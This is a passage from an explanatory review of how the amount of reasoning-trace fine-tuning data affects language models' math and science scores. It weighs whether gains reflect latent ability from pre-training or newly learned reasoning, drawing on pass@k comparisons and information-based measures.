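The larger student was still learning. It gained another 15 points between the smallest dataset and the largest, and it had less room to improve because it was already much closer to R1's score. The larger student also kept improving in Meta's NaturalThoughts experiments. From 1,000 to 100,000 examples, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in data for the 8B Llama student and by about 2 for the 70B student. On SuperGPQA, the larger student gained slightly more than the smaller one. So a ninefold difference in model size had little effect on how much extra data helped in those tests.

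### Llama after a hundred thousand examples

Fine-tuning on a large dataset may depend less on the model's earlier knowledge of mathematics than fine-tuning on a small one. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples. Llama scored lower than Qwen on both AIME25 (30.3 against 41.0) and MATH500 (83.8 against 89.0).

But Llama also started with lower math scores. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), it solved none of the AIME25 problems in eight attempts at each. Meta's researchers measured its MATH500 score at 49.1.

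| Student | AIME25 before | AIME25 after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 30.3 | 49.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 41.0 | 70.8 | 89.0 |

Llama gained about 30 points on AIME25, compared with 33 for Qwen. On MATH500, Llama gained almost 35 points and Qwen gained 18, though Qwen had less room to improve. Fine-tuning removed a similar share of each model's errors on MATH500, 68% for Llama and 62% for Qwen. Llama's starting scores come from other laboratories, so its gains could be off by several points.

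A thousand examples helped Llama much less. In Meta's experiments, a thousand randomly chosen examples raised its MATH500 score by 8.7 points, and LIMO's examples raised it by less. This fits the prediction that a student with less mathematical knowledge needs more examples. However, the small Qwen student also gained only 3.7 points on MATH500 from s1.1's thousand examples, so Llama's size may matter as much as its pre-training.

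Among the models DeepSeek distilled using 800,000 examples, the 8B Llama model scored 50.4 on AIME24, only 5 points below the 7B model, which started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics. With LIMO's 800 examples, the gap between the older and newer 32B Qwen models was 54 points. These are different pairs of models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a large dataset could plausibly supply some of what a model missed in pre-training.

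### Small students that get worse before they improve

Fine-tuning on a few thousand long reasoning traces makes some models worse. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 mathematics problems. Each problem had one correct trace from R1. They measured each model's average score on AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500.

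Training on 8,000 examples lowered the scores across all sizes and families. The 14B Qwen model fell from 50 to 45, and Google's Gemma-3-1B fell from 24 to about 6. Larger models recovered with less data:

- The 14B model was well above its starting score with 16,000 examples and reached 66 with 32,000.
- The 1.5B Qwen model needed 32,000 examples to rise slightly above its starting score.
- The 0.5B Qwen model and Gemma-3-1B never recovered. With 220,000 examples, they scored 11 and 15, compared with 14 and 24 before training.

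Luo and colleagues think the models learned to imitate the style of long reasoning before they could reason reliably at that length. Before training, fewer than 5% of the Qwen models' answers to MATH500 problems included rechecking or reconsideration. After training on 8,000 examples, about 75% did, and those answers were much longer, with more steps where errors could compound.

To test this explanation, they wrote 400 arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations each, which require little knowledge or strategy. After training on 8,000 examples, the 7B Qwen model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30%. On one problem, the original 3B model correctly calculated a sum as 11,440 in a few lines. The version trained on 8,000 examples produced more than 5,000 tokens, with "wait" repeated throughout, and arrived at 11,430. After 64,000 examples, the model still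 checked its work at length but got the right answer.

This seems to contradict the retest of s1.1, in which a thousand examples improved a 7B student on every mathematics test. Training settings may explain the difference. Luo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times LIMO's and, for the smallest dataset, batches of 8 examples instead of 64. Large updates from so few examples could damage a model whatever the traces contained. They also stopped answers at 16,384 tokens, half of LIMO's limit, which lowers the scores of a model that has just learned to write long answers. That limit probably explains less of the drop in arithmetic, where answers were much shorter.

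The recovery is less open to the objection that larger datasets simply got more training, because Luo and colleagues increased the batch size as the data grew. That kept the number of updates from rising:

- 8,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4,000 updates
- 32,000 × 4 ÷ 32 = 4,000 updates
- 128,000 × 3 ÷ 128 = 3,000 updates

More updates therefore can't explain why the larger datasets worked better. But the larger batches made each update less noisy, which may account for some of the recovery.

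Models of other sizes show a similar dip. The OpenThoughts 7B student got worse at programming with 1,000 examples and recovered somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000. Sun and colleagues' 32B student got worse at AIME24 with 100 examples and had recovered by 200. These results suggest that larger students recover with fewer examples, but size alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 200 examples for a 32B model and 16,000 for a 14B model.

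A low score right after fine-tuning can also understate what a small model has learned. Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of the 0.5B Qwen model. The copy first fine-tuned on 128,000 traces began below the original model's score but finished 13% above it. A copy that was not fine-tuned on the traces improved only slightly.

### A small dataset on top of a large one

The clearest recent claim for small datasets comes from a student that had already trained on a large one. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Law*, report that fewer than a thousand examples can beat the usual relationship between dataset size and score. Their method has three steps:

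1. Choose the teacher by trial. They collected one trace per question from each candidate, fine-tuned the student on each set, and kept the teacher that produced the best student. QwQ-32B won, although the other three candidates all scored higher than it on both AIME24 and AIME25.
2. Filter the examples. They removed traces that were too long, badly formatted or wrong, and then removed questions the student usually solved.
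3. Add variety. They collected several traces for each remaining question and kept the ones whose text differed most.

They started with s1's thousand questions, and the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The scores are averages over 16 runs:

| Training data | Examples | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 65.6 | 53.5 |
| All s1 questions | 1,000 | 79.6 | 73.2 |
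| Correct traces only | 830 | 80.0 | 75.2 |
| Hard questions only | 237 | 79.4 | 72.3 |
| Hard questions, several traces each | 965 | 81.9 | 77.3 |

The final model outscored its teacher, which Wu and colleagues measured at 76.3 on AIME24 and 67.3 on AIME25. The method also worked for programming, where 925 examples raised the score on hard LiveCodeBench problems from 10.4 to 28.4.

These are impressive gains from so little data, but the student had already learned from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, which brought its total to about 801,000. Wu and colleagues say which student they used, and their main plot compares only models that started from it. The trend they broke is in how much a final round of training adds, so it is weak evidence about how many examples a model needs in total.

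Their own comparison of students shows how much the earlier training mattered. They fine-tuned the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same thousand questions:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary, AIME24 | Ordinary, AIME25 | Distilled, AIME24 | Distilled, AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 10.0 | 65.6 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 traces from R1 | 57.1 | 46.9 | 74.0 | 65.8 |
| 1,000 traces from QwQ-32B | 67.5 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 73.2 |

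The distilled student scored 12 points higher than the other student on both contests after training on the same QwQ traces. A thousand examples didn't make up for the 800,000 that the other student lacked, so this result counts against the no-further-gain claim, even though the paper presents its findings as a challenge to scaling.

In another of the table's results, one of the best for small datasets, the ordinary model trained on a thousand QwQ traces scored higher than the distilled model without them, by 2 points on AIME24 and more than 7 on AIME25. On these contests, training on a thousand traces from one teacher worked at least as well as training on DeepSeek's whole dataset.

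The traces from R1 allow a closer comparison of quantity because the two students have nearly the same teacher and the same tests. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples produced scores 8.6 points higher on AIME24 and 6.7 higher on AIME25 than the 1,000 examples did. That is a gain of between 2 and 3 points per tenfold increase in data, much less than the 7B OpenThoughts student gained. The comparison still isn't exact, since the starting checkpoints and the mix of subjects differed.

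More data may also have helped within the final round. Going from 237 examples to 965, with the same questions, raised the AIME25 score by 5 points. The extra traces also added variety and led to about four times as many updates, so the gain could have come from the number of examples, their variety or the additional updates.

### Reasoning traces in pre-training

The earlier training of DeepSeek's distilled model is public knowledge, but examples are harder to count when a model learned from them in pre-training. DeepSeek's entire fine-tuning set is about 4.3 billion tokens, which would be only 0.03% of a 15-trillion-token pre-training run. A developer could include that many tokens of reasoning traces, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them, without noticeably changing the overall mix. Anyone who later fine-tuned the model on a thousand examples would unknowingly be adding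 to a large dataset.

This problem is less likely to affect the original small-set results than newer ones. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, four months before R1, so its pre-training data can't have included R1's traces, though it could have included solutions from other models. Before fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen2.5 models rarely rechecked their work in the answers that Luo and colleagues examined, which is some evidence against heavy exposure to long reasoning. But Alibaba's post-training may have taught them to answer briefly, which would hide habits they had picked up earlier.

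Fine-tuning results from newer models call for more caution because these models already score well. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, the 2026 benchmark in which Llama-3.1-8B solved no AIME25 problems, reports averages of 58.3 for Qwen3-4B and 61.2 for Qwen3-8B without further fine-tuning. Both are higher than the 53.3 that the OpenThoughts 7B student reached with 1.2 million examples. If someone fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a thousand examples and reported a score of 65, most of that score would be due to Alibaba's training.

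A low starting score doesn't rule out earlier exposure, because a model may have learned to reason at length without doing so by default. The starting score also doesn't predict how much a small dataset will help. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-4, which started level with Qwen2.5-32B on AIME24 and 7 points ahead on AIME25. After both models were trained on the same thousand QwQ traces, Phi-4 was 17 points behind on AIME24 and 19 behind on AIME25. Phi-4 is smaller and had different pre-training, and we can't tell from this experiment which of these caused the gap.

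Earlier exposure might also help explain why Olmo3-7B did as well with 400 repeated examples as with 3,200, while Qwen3-4B did much worse with 400. The study that found this didn't test that explanation, and Luo and colleagues say they didn't isolate the effect of pre-training data either. A direct test would be to pre-train two copies of a model on the same text, with reasoning traces added for only one, and compare how quickly each improves with fine-tuning.

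## Does a rising curve count against latent ability?

A rising curve is good evidence against the idea that a thousand examples bring out everything a model can do. It is weak evidence about where the ability came from, because scores can also rise as a model learns to use existing skills more reliably. A better test is whether fine-tuning lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before in hundreds of attempts. One such comparison suggests that training on a strong teacher's traces does add new abilities.

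### From a thousand examples to latent ability

Muennighoff and colleagues offered latent ability as a hypothesis to explain s1's results. Ye and colleagues went further, claiming that the amount of data needed to bring out reasoning (the "elicitation threshold") depends on the model's existing knowledge and the quality of the examples, not on the difficulty of the task. They regard reinforcement learning as a compute-intensive search for reasoning traces that people could choose directly.

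Yang (2026), an s1 co-author, makes the boldest version of the latent-ability claim in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation that covers s1. Yang infers that reasoning "must already be latent in the pretrained weights" if 1,000 examples are enough to elicit it, and concludes that pre-training sets a ceiling that no later training can raise. But Yang leaves open whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's distilled model.

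The inference depends on the assumption that a thousand examples are too few to teach a model to reason. At 10,000 tokens each, a thousand traces come to 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token pre-training run. But a short text can teach something new if it can be described briefly. A page of instructions can teach long division to someone who can already multiply and subtract. A thousand traces might likewise teach a model to check its work and try a second method, which would be a new procedure built from old skills.

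Another experiment in the dissertation shows how much data a model can need to learn new facts. Yang trained Llama 3 8B on material about 265 articles and stories, then asked it multiple-choice questions without showing it the texts. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens didn't help. Training on 455 million tokens that GPT-4 Turbo had written about the same texts raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. In s1, reasoning improved with far less data. This difference gives the inference some support, although the tasks and models were very different.

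### The counter-inference

Critics can argue that if the model already has the ability and a thousand examples bring it out, more examples shouldn't help. Since scores keep rising up to a million examples, they can conclude that fine-tuning must be teaching the model something new.

Raghavendra and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data, mostly up to 10,000 examples, for mathematics, programming, questions that require several facts, and following instructions. Performance roughly fitted

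P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor, so the formula must fail before scores reach 100%. They called the superficial alignment hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

However, their explanation also allows for the opposite view. They write that models improve their reasoning during post-training, "or learn to apply it effectively", and the second possibility is elicitation. Their error counts don't show which is correct either. For Llama-3 8B in mathematics, total mistakes correlated closely with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98), but also with formatting errors (r² = 0.93), and the comparison covered only four versions of the model.

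Gradual elicitation can produce a rising curve without making any new problem solvable. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 92.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% | 64.1% |
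| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

Suppose fine-tuning raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 60%. The pass@1 score rises by 59 points, but the model could already solve the problem within a few hundred attempts before fine-tuning. If larger datasets raise the success rate further, the data-scaling curve keeps rising.

The shape of a curve can't show whether fine-tuning draws out latent ability or teaches something new, because either can produce a steady rise or a plateau. In Yang's experiment with facts, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis. Yang's mathematical model of that process predicts an eventual plateau, when there are no more relations to learn from the source texts. A plateau in reasoning could similarly mean that the student has learned all its teacher can teach it, as may have happened with s1 and its teacher, Gemini.

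A toy model leads to the same conclusion. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyzed a model that learns to solve linear regression by imitating a teacher's steps. Past a threshold amount of data, it reproduces the teacher's procedure exactly, and further examples don't improve it. In some settings, more data first makes long reasoning worse, much like the dip that Luo and colleagues found in small language models. The toy model has no earlier training, so both the dip and the plateau come from new learning.

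### Problems the starting model never solves

Large values of k offer a more direct test. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and Llama-3.1-8B, with no worked examples in the prompt.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32B starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but leaves it unable to find some others. This is close to pure elicitation, since training raises the pass@1 score without widening the range of problems the model can solve.

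Yue and colleagues got a different result for distillation. They compared one of DeepSeek's 7B students with its starting model and found that distillation had expanded the range of problems it could solve. They concluded that a student can learn new reasoning patterns from its teacher. This is in tension with Ye and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on chosen traces bring out the same latent ability. But the evidence comes from one student trained on 800,000 examples, so it doesn't show whether a thousand would have had the same effect.

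A plausible reason for the difference is that in distillation the teacher supplies a complete trace, even when the student couldn't have found one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning gets no useful signal from problems a model never solves, because none of its attempts earn a reward. The paper argues that a curriculum can overcome this limit, which distillation avoids.

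Lucky guesses complicate all these comparisons. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning traces for AIME24 problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model had at least one valid trace for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. For similarly hard questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the starting model had one for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, although six AIME problems is a very small sample.

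*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), a reply to Yue and colleagues, counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is correct too. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and found that the starting model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, while the trained model's reasoning was usually correct. Ordinary pass@k would then overstate the starting model's latent ability. However, an 8B model judged the reasoning and could have made mistakes. The result is also compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding, since a model can write many flawed solutions to a problem and an occasional valid one.

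Muennighoff and colleagues ran a test that looks similar but measures something different. They sampled up to 64 answers per problem from s1's starting model and took the most common one, but this didn't match s1's performance. Majority voting fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one, so a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts would still fail the test.

Most of the data-scaling studies don't allow enough attempts per problem to distinguish latent ability from new ability. On the 12 hard AIME24 problems in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the starting 32B model scored 1.0%, or one correct answer in 96 attempts. OpenThinker2, trained on a million examples, scored 64.6%. Eight attempts per problem are too few to show how much of that gain is elicitation. If the starting model's true success rate were 1% on every problem, it would probably solve nearly all of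 them within 256 attempts, and the whole gain could be elicitation. But it may have been able to solve only the problem it got right, in which case much of the gain would be new ability.

A better experiment would take the starting model and students trained on 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples from the same pool, give each about a thousand attempts per problem, and check the reasoning behind each success. Even if the starting model failed every attempt at a problem, that wouldn't prove it could never solve it. After 256 failures in a row, for example, the true success rate could still be about 1%.

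### Transfer to untrained subjects

If fine-tuning on mathematics also makes a model better at science, it must be changing how the model uses knowledge it already had. As evidence of this kind of generalization, LIMO's abstract reports a 40.5-point advantage across ten benchmarks over a model trained on much more data. The revised LIMO's average was 28 points above that of its own starting model, but most of the ten benchmarks tested mathematics.

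The GPQA result is more useful because LIMO's examples are mathematics problems, which can't have taught the student much biology or chemistry. The student's GPQA score rose by almost 23 points in LIMO's own tests, though the lower scores Sun and colleagues reported suggest a gain closer to 10. Either way, the student probably made better use of scientific knowledge from its earlier training, but it could have done so by learning a new general procedure.

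Later examples seem to transfer less. In the experiments with chemistry data and C++ solutions, extra examples helped mainly on the tasks they covered. A model may therefore learn general habits from early examples and more specific skills from later ones. But fine-tuning could also elicit latent abilities one subject at a time, so poor transfer doesn't prove that the later gains came from new abilities.

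### New facts or a new procedure

Fine-tuning can add facts, as Raghavendra and colleagues showed with 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question and a two-step question, such as who a singer was and then who the singer's father was. They tested the pre-trained model and a version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

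| Source of the news | Pre-trained, direct | Pre-trained, two-step | Fine-tuned, direct | Fine-tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Further training on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| Event included in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Training on the events roughly doubled the fine-tuned model's two-step score, which contradicts the claim, taken literally, that all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. The direct scores in that row are less informative because the direct questions were also the training prompts.

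Elicitation matters here too. The pre-trained model answered only 49% of direct questions correctly even when the prompt contained the event. Fine-tuning on older questions, which contained none of the news, raised this to 86%. Much of that gain must have come from better use of information already in the prompt.

Training on reasoning traces probably changes a model's procedure more than its factual knowledge. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, student models learned well even from wrong answers and from problems they could already solve. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) links the gains from a small set of traces to the habits of trying several approaches and monitoring one's own reasoning. These findings suggest that traces elicit a latent ability or teach a new general procedure, rather than new mathematical facts, but they don't show which of the two happens.

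### Measuring how much information a model needs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to make the hypothesis measurable by asking how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the model's weights. They define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

C(T_δ) is the same length without access to the model, and the information the model contains about the task is the difference:

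I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

On this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that need a long program without a pre-trained model need only a short one with it. No one can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built programs of different lengths and measured their scores. Some contained a prompt, others training examples compressed using the model's predictions, and others extra weights. Each program's length is an upper limit on the shortest length needed for its score, since a shorter program might do as well.

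On GSM8K, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program some 275 times as long, about 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Supporters of the hypothesis can cite the large gain from the first 545 bytes, though critics can reply that the next 6 points took far more information.

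Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra's group that a slow rise at the top doesn't refute the hypothesis, because their definition includes the target score. They similarly reject an argument by Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), who trained only a model's output layer and concluded from the poor results that reasoning requires more than superficial knowledge, because other short programs did much better. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off for a "short" program or a "high" score, so almost any rising curve is compatible with the hypothesis.

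Their comparison of pre-trained and post-trained models is consistent with both elicitation and new learning. The best program for the pre-trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached 58.4% on GSM8K and was about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly raised that score. Post-training therefore allowed a much shorter program to reach strong performance, as elicitation would. It also raised the best score by 24 points, which could be new learning. But the post-training data included GSM8K training problems, and a better program for the pre-trained model might exist.

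The researchers didn't test long reasoning traces, but rough arithmetic shows how the measure would apply. If a student can compress traces to half a bit per token, a thousand OpenThoughts3 traces would take about 0.7 megabytes and the full dataset about 0.9 gigabytes. The extra data improves scores, but many traces may repeat the same lessons, so 0.9 gigabytes is only an upper limit on the information needed.

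### The version that survives

The large-data results rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that a thousand examples bring out all of a model's reasoning ability. They are weaker evidence against the claim that most of the ability comes from pre-training, because gradual elicitation could explain much of the later rise. The pass@k result for DeepSeek's student is more direct evidence against that claim, but it needs repeating with other students and dataset sizes.

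Yang's claim about a ceiling is harder to defend. By definition, training can't elicit an ability the model doesn't have. But if the claim is that later training can't add abilities, the distilled student is evidence against it.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. Pre-training greatly reduces the information a model needs from fine-tuning to reach a good score, though not necessarily its best score. This explains why LIMO's 800 examples helped a newer 32B Qwen model so much more than an older one, and it is compatible with further gains from a million examples. It doesn't settle how much of those gains is new ability.
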